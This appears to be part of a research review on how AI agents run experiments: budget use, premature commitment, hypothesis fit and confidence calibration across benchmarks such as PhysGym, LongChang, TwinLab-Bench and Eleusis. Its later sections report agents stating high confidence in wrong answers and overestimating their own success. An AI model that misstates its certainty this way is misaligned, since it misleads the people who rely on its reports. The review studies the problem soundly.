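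Three of the agents rely on language models. The first only prompts a model for scenes and guesses. The second, a Bayesian agent, keeps a set of possible rules in English and reweights them after every scene. The third uses a model to name features in the scenes, then searches for rules built from those features. The researchers ran each agent with four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra at a low reasoning setting. They also built an "oracle" agent and gave it nearly all the vocabulary used to write the rules, along with a vision system trained on these scenes. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

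| Player | Games won | Scenes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 8–36% | 36–53% |
| Bayesian agent | 14–27% | 76–81% |
| Feature search | 11–36% | 59–72% |
| Oracle | 92% | 71% |
| Humans (six of the games) | 73% | 54% |

With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the Bayesian agent predicted 81% of scenes correctly but won only 16% of its games. The prompted GPT-5.6 Terra got 36% of its predictions right, which is worse than tossing a coin, and won 34% of its games. The 19 human players were also poor at predicting. They played only six games, so their win rate isn't directly comparable with the agents' overall figures, but they won at least half of their games at every level of difficulty. On the same six games, the Bayesian agent won only when the rule was of the simplest type.

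These predictions are a poor measure of understanding because the players choose the scenes themselves. A scene similar to an earlier one is easy to predict and teaches the player little. The most informative scenes split the remaining rules evenly, and a player who picks them should expect to be wrong about half the time. The humans' 54% is therefore compatible with good experimenting. The Bayesian agent's accuracy may come partly from choosing easy scenes. In a text-only version of the game, more than a quarter of its experiments with the two GPT models exactly repeated an earlier scene.

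Hypothesis-data fit is measured separately, as the share of scenes already seen that a guessed rule classifies correctly. Human guesses averaged about 90%, while those of the Bayesian and feature-search agents stayed below 80% for most of the game. A fit of 80% is less impressive than it sounds because the labels are only yes or no, so even a useless rule can match about half of them.

The humans also often guessed rules that contradicted something they had seen, and some said that late in the game they struggled to find a rule that covered everything. But a guess in ZendoWorld isn't final, so a player who is stuck may reasonably offer an imperfect rule to get a counterexample.

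The agents' hypotheses also fit the data poorly in part because the agents misread the images. An agent that mistakes a wedge for a pyramid may hold a rule that perfectly fits the records as it misread them. When exact descriptions replaced the images, the feature-search agent's win rate with one model, Gemma, rose from 11% to 56%. The Bayesian agent improved with only one of the four models, so most of its difficulty was probably in finding the rule.

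To measure the quality of the experiments, the researchers had a program list up to 20 of the most probable rules that still matched every scene. They scored each new scene by how evenly it would split them:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the total probability of the rules that the scene obeys. An even split scores 1 bit, a 95-to-5 split scores about 0.29, and a scene that obeys all the rules or none of them scores 0.

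In the text-only games with GPT-5.6 Terra, the oracle's scenes averaged 0.54 bits and randomly generated scenes averaged 0.39. The feature-search agent averaged 0.25, and the other two agents were below 0.2. By this measure, all three agents would have learned more from building scenes at random. Misread images can't explain these low scores, because the games had no images.

The measure favors the oracle because the oracle searches for rules in almost the same vocabulary that the scoring program uses. An agent considering different rules might choose a scene that separates those rules well and still get a low score. But exact repeats give the agent no new information, whatever rules it is considering, because the game has no noise.

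### Close fits and wrong equations in PhysGym

*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) separately measures whether an agent finds the true equation and how well the agent's equation fits the data it collected. The benchmark turns 97 physics problems into simulations and gives the agent up to 100 experiments to find each equation. Computer algebra software tests whether the agent's equation is equivalent to the true one. A language model also checks, because the software sometimes fails to read a correct answer, and the equation counts as correct if either accepts it. The benchmark scores fit with R², mean squared error and two other measures.

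Removing background information reduced the share of equations the agents found much more than it reduced their fit to the data. With a full description of the problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 66% of the equations and OpenAI's o4-mini found 63%. With no description and anonymous variable names, they found 31% and 28%. Chen and colleagues report only a modest decline in fit for these two models over the same range, but they used the best fit among all the hypotheses tested in a run, which makes the agents look better. These models are old, and newer ones may recover far more of the equations, but the examples still show how a wrong equation can fit the data.

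In one problem the agent has to find the electric charge density at a distance r from the center of a plane. The true law is

σ = 2ε₀E₀a / √(a² − r²),

where E₀ is a field strength, a is a length and ε₀ is a physical constant that the agent can vary in the simulation. With anonymous names, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 16 observations and settled on 2a/√(a² − 1), with a mean squared error below 0.00001. This is exactly the true law when ε₀, E₀ and r are all 1. The model had presumably varied only a, so its records had nothing to say about the other three inputs. When the researchers let it continue to 26 observations, it found the full law. In this case the unused budget clearly mattered, and a check against the first 16 records would not have revealed it.

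With the original variable names but no explanation of them, the same model made 20 observations and proposed

σ = (8/√3) × ε₀E₀ × √(0.2r/a + 0.15).

This formula looks very different from the true law, but the two agree exactly at r = a/4 and r = a/2. At r = 0.8a, the proposed formula is 23% too low. An agent that had tested only the first two ratios would see a perfect fit, no matter how many values of E₀ it had tried with them.

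Chen and colleagues report a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁷ for this formula, but that may be weak evidence of a good fit. The physical value of ε₀ is about 9 × 10⁻¹², so if the agent used it, all the charge densities were tiny. At a field strength of 100 and a small r, a formula that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Dividing each error by the size of the measured result, as Murphy does, avoids this problem.

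A test for exact recovery can also be too strict. In another problem, the true formula contains the constant 4√(13/23). Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same formula but wrote the constant as 3.0072, which is correct to four decimal places, yet Chen and colleagues discuss this answer alongside failed attempts. When given more background information, the model answered 3, which is wrong by about 0.2%. Both answers would pass a fit score with a tolerance of 1% and fail a strict symbolic test.

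### Choosing a law by its training score

Choosing between hypotheses by how well they fit the collected data can also mislead a system. Murphy tested a rival system, LLM-AutoSciLab, on simulated enzyme reactions in which seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity, determine the reaction rate. When the system had 10 observations, its errors on new experiments rose sharply.

Murphy traced the problem to how the system ranked its candidate laws. It scored most of them on validation data, observations held back while the system fitted the law's constants. But it scored power laws in all seven variables on the same training data used to fit their constants. Such a law multiplies the seven inputs together, each raised to its own exponent, so it has seven exponents and a multiplier to adjust. These eight numbers can closely fit almost any set of 10 or fewer observations, so the power laws ranked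 first whether or not they were true.

When Murphy changed the code to rank every candidate on the same held-back observations, the error at 10 observations fell by a factor of about nine, though a smaller spike remained. Results at the other budgets didn't change. The system had the same data before and after the change, so the mistake was in how it used the data.

With 15 observations of a reaction that had an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the system proposed a power law with temperature raised to the power 25.8. The law's error on new conditions was 15 times the passing threshold. But the power laws weren't always a bad choice. In another reaction the true law was a power law, and the system passed. Murphy's own agent failed on that reaction because it had chosen a formula that levels off at high concentrations.

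## How much of the budget agents use, and what unused budget shows

Budget utilisation is the share of the experiment budget that an agent uses before a run ends. An agent that runs 6 of 12 permitted experiments has a utilisation of 50%. This is the easiest sign of early stopping to measure, because it requires neither knowing the hidden mechanism nor having a hypothesis that a program can run. It is also easy to misread, because it depends on the limit the designers set as well as on what the agent did.

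### What moves the percentage

If an agent runs n experiments under a limit of B, its utilisation is n/B. If the limit doubles and the agent behaves as before, utilisation halves. Utilisation is also lower on easy tasks, because the agent needs fewer experiments to find the answer.

One way around this is to compare what agents spend with what the task requires. A four-variable CausaLab run that stops halfway has already made about twice as many interventions as a perfect reasoner would need. Wan and Zhu (2026), in *TwinLab-Bench*, set most budgets at one to three times what an expert's solution uses, with a median of 1.6. Failed runs there spent a median of 91% of the budget, which is roughly 1.5 times the expert's spending. So agents in the two benchmarks did fairly similar amounts of experimenting for what their tasks required, though one utilisation figure is about 50% and the other is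 91%. (This is a rough comparison. It multiplies two medians, and a perfect reasoner is a stricter standard than a real laboratory's expert.)

What unused budget shows also depends on the scoring rules. In ARC-AGI-3, the number of actions affects the score, so an agent that leaves actions unused may be playing well.

An agent can also have budget left over because the remainder is too small to buy another experiment. In *DrugTargetWorld*, the simulated biobank, agents look for proteins that cause heart disease and can buy two kinds of experiment. A cell perturbation costs $150,000, and a knockdown, which follows the effect over five years, costs $400,000. An agent with $450,000 that buys one knockdown has used 89% of its budget, and the remaining $50,000 is too little for either experiment.

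Many agents also work under more than one limit. DrugTargetWorld allows 30 turns per episode, and the model Devstral Small reached that limit in 53 of its 60 episodes. Any research money left in those episodes wouldn't show that the model had chosen to stop early.

### About 40 turns, whatever the limit

The clearest evidence that the percentage of the budget agents use can depend on the size of the budget comes from LongChang, a set of simulated rooms in which agents push, throw and hold objects and can build their own measuring devices. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models in these rooms. This group is different from the one behind CausaLab. Fourteen of the 15 rooms have one altered law of physics. In one of them, a force accelerates a red ball northward, and any push or throw switches the force off for ten seconds.

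Nobody tells the agents that anything is unusual. The prompt asks them to explore freely and report what they learn, within 100 turns, and they can finish sooner by writing "DONE". A report counts as a discovery if it identifies the altered law and the recorded experiments support everything it claims. Five of the 12 models show the range of behavior:

| Model | Average turns | Runs that stopped early | Law correct | Claims supported | Discovery |
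|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 10.9 | 100% | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 39.3 | 100% | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Grok-4.7 | 85.2 | 24.4% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 100% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.6 | 97.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6-Astra was the only one of the 12 to make any discoveries. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave it a limit of either 100 or 500 turns. It used about the same number on average with each limit (42.2 and 41.4), so the share of the budget it used fell from 42% to 8%. Its discovery rate was 16.7% with 100 turns and 14.3% with 500, which appears to be a difference of one run in 42.

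More experiments might still have helped, since the model ran almost none and sometimes stopped with questions unresolved. For example, one report established that two red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

When told that the laws might be altered and given a clue about the room, GPT-6-Astra used fewer turns (30.9 instead of 39.3), and its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. That increase is about five runs in 42 and could be chance, but there was no sign that using less of the budget did any harm.

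Gemini-3.7-Flash stops earliest in the group. In the room with the northward force, it saw the red ball start moving again after a pause but carried on with its planned tests. GPT-6-Astra saw a similar restart, put off its planned collision test, measured the delay and found the law. An agent that stops after 11 turns has little time for that kind of follow-up. But Gemini's early stopping is hard to call early commitment, because it had no set question to answer. It may have explored the room, concluded that it had something to report and done what the prompt asked.

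Grok-4.7 stopped early least often and discovered nothing. It averaged 85.2 turns, but about three quarters of its runs reached the 100-turn limit, so the rest must have averaged about 39. Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same average, but all its runs stopped before the limit. The early-stopping rate is even less informative than the average, since it is 100% both for a model that averages 11 turns and for one that averages 86.

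Some of the turns counted as used budget achieved nothing because the action failed. Failed actions made up between 17% and 20% of turns for the two GLM models and 33% for Kimi-K3.

The scoring may also favor short runs. A single unsupported claim makes a report fail the support check, and an agent that explores for longer has more to make claims about. The five models that averaged more than 80 turns almost never passed the check. Claude Opus 5 named the right law nearly as often as GPT-6-Astra, but none of its reports passed. Length can't be the whole explanation, because three models that averaged between 36 and 46 turns also never passed.

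### When failed runs spend less than successful ones

In CausaLab, successful and failed runs stopped at about the same point. The result was different in TwinLab-Bench, whose 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories. The agent starts with the notes and data a laboratory had at some point in its work. It describes the experiments it wants in ordinary language, and a second agent, which has the laboratory's full records and programs built from them, returns the readings. The budget is measured in units such as laboratory days. An agent passes if its report gets full credit on every core item, and some items require evidence the agent obtained during the run.

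Wan and Zhu compared spending on the 40 tasks that charge for experiments:

| Runs | Number | Spent at least 99% of budget | Median share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, passed | 160 | 52% | 99% |
| All agents, failed | 479 | 40% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, passed | 19 | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, failed | 21 | 24% | 85% |

Claude Opus 5.5 used essentially the whole budget in 12 of its 19 successful runs and five of its 21 failed ones. If the runs were independent and otherwise alike, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the successes and failures came from different tasks, with different amounts of slack in their budgets. The rubric also gives credit for verification, so a run that uses its last laboratory days for a control experiment is more likely to pass partly because of that credit. Still, this is better evidence against stopping early than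 anything in CausaLab or LongChang.

The failed runs would not necessarily have passed if they had used the rest of their budget. Half of Opus 5.5's failed runs had used at least 85% of it. Wan and Zhu reran the eight failed runs that had used at least 90%, this time with twice the budget. Two passed, one on radiocarbon dating and one on matching battery cells. Of the other six, four failed a core item that they had also failed the first time, and three used less than 70% of the new budget.

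Even the two successes may not be due to the extra money, because the test didn't repeat any failed runs with the original budget for comparison. Agents' results vary between attempts. DeepSeek-flash attempted every task three times, and its average score ranged from 15.9 to 21.9 out of 100. The test also left out the 13 failed runs that had stopped with more than 10% unspent. Doubling their budget would not have addressed the problem, since they hadn't used up the original budget.

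The causes of failure in the failed runs are more informative than how much of the budget they used. Wan and Zhu classified 16 failures by Opus 5.5 on tasks that require experiments. In seven, the agent accepted a mechanism without testing it against an alternative. In four, it chose a procedure based on weak early evidence, such as a comparison with too few samples. In one, it used up a scarce material before the experiment that should have determined how to use it. In the remaining four, it made mistakes in interpreting the results or writing the report.

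In one task, an assay of sugar in oysters reads about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, then measured the samples again and blamed the calibration. The real cause was a one-microliter transfer that delivered only about 70% of the sample, and the agent never tested that step. Measuring the samples again couldn't have exposed the mistake, because the same faulty transfer would give the same low reading. Using more of the budget on repeats would have raised the agent's utilisation without correcting its explanation.

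At least some of those seven runs probably fit the definition of premature commitment, since the budgets were large enough for the expert's route and a few plausible alternatives. But the summary figures don't break down the remaining budget by type of failure, so we can't tell how many of the seven had enough left to run the missing test.

### Spending more without doing better

DrugTargetWorld gave nine models budgets of $0, $450,000 or $2 million. The agent had money to spend in 360 episodes but received at least one experiment in only 143 of them. The three highest-scoring models accounted for 76.5% of the 413 experiments, although they ran only a third of the 360 episodes.

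The top models bought more experiments and also scored higher, but the comparison between budgets doesn't show that the experiments raised their scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.13 points higher out of 100 with $2 million than with nothing, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.07 points higher, although they spent 93% and 95% of the money. With the large budget, Claude Opus 5 found 65% of the proteins that cause disease and GPT-5.6 Sol found 60%. Both found 64% without any budget.

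One reason is that they didn't run the experiments they most needed. In 15 of the 20 simulated biobanks, one protein causes disease slowly over several years and another only tracks it. A knockdown experiment can distinguish the two proteins when the biobank data can't. None of the 413 experiments tested a protein from any of these pairs.

The scoring also gives agents limited reason to spend their budget. When the data can't separate a pair, an agent can get up to 17.5 points by saying that the question is unresolved, and 25 by testing the right protein and naming it as the cause. An agent that spends nothing and admits its uncertainty may therefore lose as little as 7.5 points on that pair, though experiments could help in other parts of the score.

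In 16 episodes the agent requested an experiment in the same turn as its final submission, and the episode ended before the result came back. These agents may have been indifferent to the result, or they may have misunderstood when the episode would end. The instructions invited agents to revise a provisional submission, but the software ended the episode as soon as it could parse one. An agent might therefore have submitted a provisional answer, expecting to update it when the result arrived. The records of budget use don't show which explanation is correct.

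A study of literature searches also found that the share of its budget an agent used did not predict whether it would benefit from a larger one. In *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents search for papers and then propose a research hypothesis, which other language models score from 1 to 10. The agents run no experiments and have no hidden truth to find, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that test hypotheses.

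The researchers gave five models limits of one to 20 calls to the search tool. The models used 36% to 68% of their calls when the limit was 10, and 21% to 38% when it was 20. Gemma-4-31b made about 3.6 calls with the limit of 10 and 4.2 with the limit of 20, so, as in LongChang, the share of calls used fell mostly because the limit was higher.

Only Qwen3.5-9b did clearly better with a limit of 20 calls than with a limit of 10, gaining 0.45 points. At the higher limit it used an average of 6.4 calls, the second fewest of the five models. MiMo-v2.5 used the most, 7.7, and its score fell by 0.31 points, a change within the noise. Mo and colleagues conclude that the share of the budget a model uses is unrelated to whether extra budget helps it. Five models, each tested on 10 topics, are too few to rule out a relationship, and one apparent gain among so many comparisons could be due to chance.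 But the results count against the simple explanation that scores level off because the models stop searching.

### Locking on when the run can't end early

Agents can commit early even when they have to use every turn, so unspent budget is not a reliable sign of early commitment. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models three search games with a fixed number of queries. The score was the best result found at any point, so there was no reward for finishing quickly, and every completed run used the whole budget by design. Each game contains a trap, an inferior solution that is easy to find early.

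In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The curve has seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak of height 20. The peak rises above the tallest low hill only in a strip about a quarter of a unit wide, so an agent that keeps querying around a low hill will never find it.

In TreeSearch, the agent moves outward from the root of a tree and sees the value of each node it queries. Three of the six branches from the root are traps. A trap starts at 2 and rises by 1 per step for six steps, then almost levels off. A good branch starts at 1 and rises by 4 per step until it reaches 45. The trap is ahead only at the first node, since by the second its value is 3 and the good branch's is 5. An agent could check the first two nodes of all six branches with 12 queries, then reach the end of a good one with 10 more. The main tests allowed 36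 to 60 queries.

In MaxSatSearch, the agent looks for the settings of 15 on-off switches that satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of the 120 conditions are copies of one condition, which requires four particular switches to be set correctly. A random setting has a one-in-16 chance of satisfying it. Until all four switches are right, the agent gets no signal about any of them, so changing one switch at a time from a bad start works poorly.

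The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long that explore first and then refine. In HillSearch, for instance, the program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found. The table gives average scores with 48 queries, and the best possible score is 1. In the rows with four threads, the model played four separate games of 12 queries each and kept the best result.

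| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four threads | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, four threads | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In HillSearch, a run that settles on the tallest low hill scores about 0.25. GPT-5 averaged 0.72, which would mean that more than a third of its runs missed the true peak if every run ended either on that hill or on the peak. The researchers also plotted failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B. In one, the model explored for six queries and then spent the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch, it chose a branch and followed it down, however good or bad it was. Raising the number of queries helped Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini much less than it helped the simple programs.

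The gains from separate threads are good evidence of early lock-in. Splitting the budget can't beat the best possible single run, because a single run could ask all the same questions. It helps if a run's fate depends mostly on its first few choices, since four threads get four first choices. JafariRaviz and colleagues model the chance of success with a budget x as q(x) = cxᵅ, where α is less than 1, so each extra query adds less than the one before. When success is rare, the combined chance for p threads is approximately

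p × q(x/p) = p¹⁻ᵅ × q(x),

which is greater than q(x). Suppose that the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget and is 10% with 48 queries. With 12 queries it is 5%, and four independent attempts give about 18.5%.

GPT-5 gained a lot from threads in TreeSearch but showed no clear gain in MaxSatSearch, where it scored 0.82 with two threads and 0.76 with four. A single run already did fairly well in MaxSatSearch, and the formula predicts little benefit from threads when that is so.

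The researchers also tried replacing the full history with a summary at regular intervals, but only on Qwen2.5-7B. With six summaries, the model's HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The researchers suspected that a long history was misleading the model. However, the summaries also listed gaps the model hadn't explored and included a question about whether it was stuck near a local maximum, and these additions could account for much of the gain.

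These are old models, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. But more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini's score in HillSearch fell from 0.77 with minimal reasoning to 0.58 with medium reasoning.

Models also settled on one option early in a simpler test with a fixed number of rounds. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model saw each helper's record before every choice, and the prompt included a reminder that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. Over 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to pick a helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, and sometimes it was the worse one.

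This mistake is easy to excuse, because even after 25 questions each, the better helper would be ahead only about three times in four, and using the worse one for all 50 questions would lose about five correct answers. The models also tended to stick to one helper when both were equally good, which does no harm. But Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly every question to a helper that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. This is harder to defend, because it would lose about 20 correct answers.

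Choi and colleagues then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B lacked a strategy or couldn't carry one out. They used a standard formula that scores each helper by its success rate plus a bonus, which is larger for helpers that have been tried less often. The helpers were now right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, the model favored the worse helper over the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than picking one at random and staying with it. When the prompt included the formula, the figure fell to 23.3%. When a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to choose, it fell to zero. Much of this small model's difficulty was therefore in doing the calculation.

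### What a low figure establishes

On its own, low budget use is little more than a reason to look more closely at a run. High budget use isn't reassuring either, as the search games show.

Unused budget is more informative when considered together with hypothesis-data fit. Suppose an agent submits an equation that contradicts its own measurements. If it has no experiments left, it may have detected the contradiction and submitted the equation anyway because it had to submit something. If half the budget remains, that explanation doesn't apply unless the agent has reached some other limit, since it could have looked for a better equation and collected more data to test it. The failed CausaLab runs had both poor fit and unused interventions, which together are stronger evidence of premature commitment than either would be alone, though they don't show that the agents were confident in their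 answers.

When the fit is good, an agent that used little of its budget may have finished or may have stopped too soon. In its search for the charge-density law in PhysGym, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 16% of its budget when it had the wrong formula and 26% when it had the right one, and both figures look like early stopping.

GPT-6-Astra's results in LongChang raise the same problem on a larger scale. Its claims almost always had experimental support, but it identified the whole law in only 19% of runs and left more than half of its turns unused. Checking its reports against the records would catch few errors. A more important check is whether the agent had enough turns left to run an experiment that could distinguish between competing hypotheses.

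## Confidence at the moment of commitment

Poor fit and unused budget don't show whether an agent was sure of its answer. It may have been certain, or it may have noticed a problem without knowing how to fix it. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of the agent's confidence.

Researchers call agents overconfident on two grounds. Some ask the agent how likely its answer is to be right and find that its estimates exceed its accuracy. Others infer confidence from the agent's decision to submit, as Yang and colleagues did in CausaLab. That inference is risky because agents don't always act on the judgments they state. Zhang and colleagues found that search agents kept querying a tool after calling its results useless, and they recommend measuring judgments and actions separately.

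### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if about 70% of the hypotheses it rates at 70% are right, and likewise for every other figure. This made-up agent is not:

| Stated confidence | Hypotheses | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its number of hypotheses:

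(20 × 10 + 30 × 20 + 50 × 30) / 100 = 23 points.

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence figures useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that always gives the same figure is perfectly calibrated if that figure equals its overall success rate. The agent in the table is right 53% of the time, so it could bring its error to zero by reporting 53% confidence every time. Its confidence would then be no help in choosing which hypotheses need another experiment.

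For that choice, right hypotheses have to get higher stated confidence than wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right hypothesis has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The made-up agent scores 0.58, so its stated confidence ranks hypotheses slightly better than chance.

### When a guess pays

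Suppose a right guess earns g points, a wrong one loses l, and not guessing earns nothing. A guess that is right with probability p gains p × g − (1 − p) × l on average, which is positive when

p > l / (g + l).

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions include a confidence threshold t, above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than t likely to be right. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

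If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. CausaLab's accuracy score treats a wrong frequency the same as no frequency, so submitting an answer is almost no evidence that the agent is confident. Stopping with experiments left is better evidence, because the agent gives up a chance to improve its answer, but an agent that is stuck might also stop early.

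Some models don't seem to compare their confidence with a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with an equivalent rule. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right.

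This may not hold for stronger models or for models allowed to reason before choosing. In that last test, Moon read the choice from the probabilities of two option letters. Qwen3-8B did follow a threshold in Ding and colleagues' box-opening game when it had the probabilities. Moon also cites an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored better by never answering.

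### Eleusis

Robert Abbott designed the card game Eleusis in the 1950s to simulate scientific discovery. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, turned it into a single-player test for 12 language models and later added three more models. The test is especially useful here because it records both a model's stated confidence and whether the model acts on it, and because delay and error both lose points.

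Each round has a secret rule about which cards the player may add to a line, such as "only red cards" or "colors must alternate". On each turn the model plays one card from a hand of 12 and learns whether the rule allows it. It may also guess the rule. A round lasts at most 30 turns, and a model that finds the rule scores

(31 − turns elapsed) − 2 × wrong guesses.

A model that finds the rule on turn 10 after two wrong guesses scores 21 − 4 = 17. The round ends early if the score falls to zero. Each model played 26 rules three times, for 78 rounds.

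On every turn the model also writes its best tentative rule and its confidence in it, from 0 to 10, whether or not it guesses. When the confidence is 5 or higher, another language model translates the rule into code, and a program checks it against the secret rule over 100 simulated continuations of the game. The simulations start from the current position, so the model isn't penalised for a difference that can no longer matter. For example, if the secret rule is "same color as the previous card" and the line began with a red card, "only red cards" counts as right.

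#### Stated confidence against accuracy

When the models stated 80% confidence, their tentative rules were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT 5.2 High was the best calibrated of the original 12 models. In the longer list of models, GPT 5.2 Pro was close to calibrated at high confidence and slightly underconfident at confidence levels 8 and 9, so Louapre's statement that all the models are overconfident is too strong for that list.

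The gap may come largely from a few hard rounds, because every turn counts separately. Suppose a model finds the rule on the first turn in each of nine easy rounds, stating 80% confidence each time, then proposes 20 wrong rules at 80% in a single hard round. It has solved nine of ten rounds but was right on only 9 of 29 turns, or 31%. The model is still poorly calibrated, since repeated failures should lower its confidence. Counting by turn also raises the measured accuracy of cautious models, because a right rule held for four turns before the model guesses it counts four times.

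#### When the models guessed

Louapre derives the threshold by comparing a guess now with a guess one turn later. Guessing now saves one point if the tentative rule is right and loses two if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the rule is right, guessing now is better when p > 2 × (1 − p), or p > 2/3.

When p is above two thirds, guessing is better than waiting, however informative the next card would be. Below two thirds, guessing can still be better, because waiting avoids the penalty only if the next card shows that the guess is wrong. If there is an even chance of that, the condition becomes p > 1 − p and the threshold drops to one half.

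Most models often guessed at a confidence of 8 but rarely below it. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on its low reasoning setting guessed almost only at 9 or 10, and Gemini guessed only a third of the time at 9. These two models were too cautious given their stated confidence, but the caution helped them given their actual success rates. If a rule rated at 80% is right only 20% of the time, guessing it changes the score by 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4 points on average. Because both models guessed less readily than their stated confidence warranted, their stated overconfidence is a poor guide to how readily they committed.

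#### Cautious and reckless models

Louapre's boldness index is the number of points a model loses per round through wrong guesses, minus the number of turns it waits while already holding the right rule. Four of the models show how it works (the figures for Gemini are approximate):

| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Points lost to them | Turns waited with the right rule | Boldness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
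| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 0.3 | 4.6 | −4.3 |
| GPT 5.2 High | 0.28 | 0.6 | 3.5 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

GPT 5.2 High solved 95% of its rounds, the highest share among the original 12 models, but averaged only 15.1 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 83% and averaged 17.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 were among the most reckless models, guessing quickly and often wrongly. They were also worse at finding rules, solving about 56% and 64% of rounds respectively, so recklessness explains only part of their low scores.

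A model can have an index near zero and still time its guesses badly. DeepSeek V3.2 is close to zero because it lost a lot both by guessing wrong and by waiting when it already had the right rule. Louapre also calculated what each model would have scored if wrong guesses carried no penalty and a tentative rule counted as soon as it was right. DeepSeek V3.2 would have gained more than four points, about as much as GPT 5.2 High. The models' ranking changed little under this scoring, which suggests that the ability to find rules mattered considerably more than the timing of guesses.

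Some of the waiting was also reasonable. When a model first writes down the right rule, it still has alternatives to rule out, and the turns it spends doing so lower its score. In a benchmark with no penalty per experiment, the GPT 5.2 models would lose no points for waiting.

One of Louapre's examples shows why confidence can't replace a check against the data. The secret rule was that ranks come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this rule but added that the suits must alternate between spades and diamonds, as they happened to do in the accepted cards, and that no rank could appear more than twice, although a third nine was already in the line. The model could have found the rank error by checking its rule against the recorded cards, but it could have found the suit error only by running another experiment. A well-calibrated confidence figure would have helped it decide whether to run one.

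The benchmark has no human baseline, and Louapre tried only one prompt, so different instructions might make the same models bolder or more careful.

### Confidence during a run

Newer models still state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100, and only 15 had one below 50.

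In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of the model estimate the chance of success at several points in 100 software-repair tasks, first from the partial record of the work and then from the finished repair.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Finished repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
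| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' estimates of success fell as the work went on, but were high again for the finished repair. The growing doubt was of little use because it was about the same in runs that later succeeded and those that later failed. At 75% of the run, Claude's average estimate was within 10 points of its success rate, but its AUROC was 0.52, practically chance. For finished repairs, the three models' AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58.

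Final confidence was much more informative in web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the last step but no higher than 0.60 halfway through. They attribute the difference to changes of direction, which they detected in 87% of runs on one benchmark. An agent that doubts its current line of search may drop it and succeed with another. Low confidence halfway through is likewise no reason to expect a wrong answer from an agent testing hypotheses.

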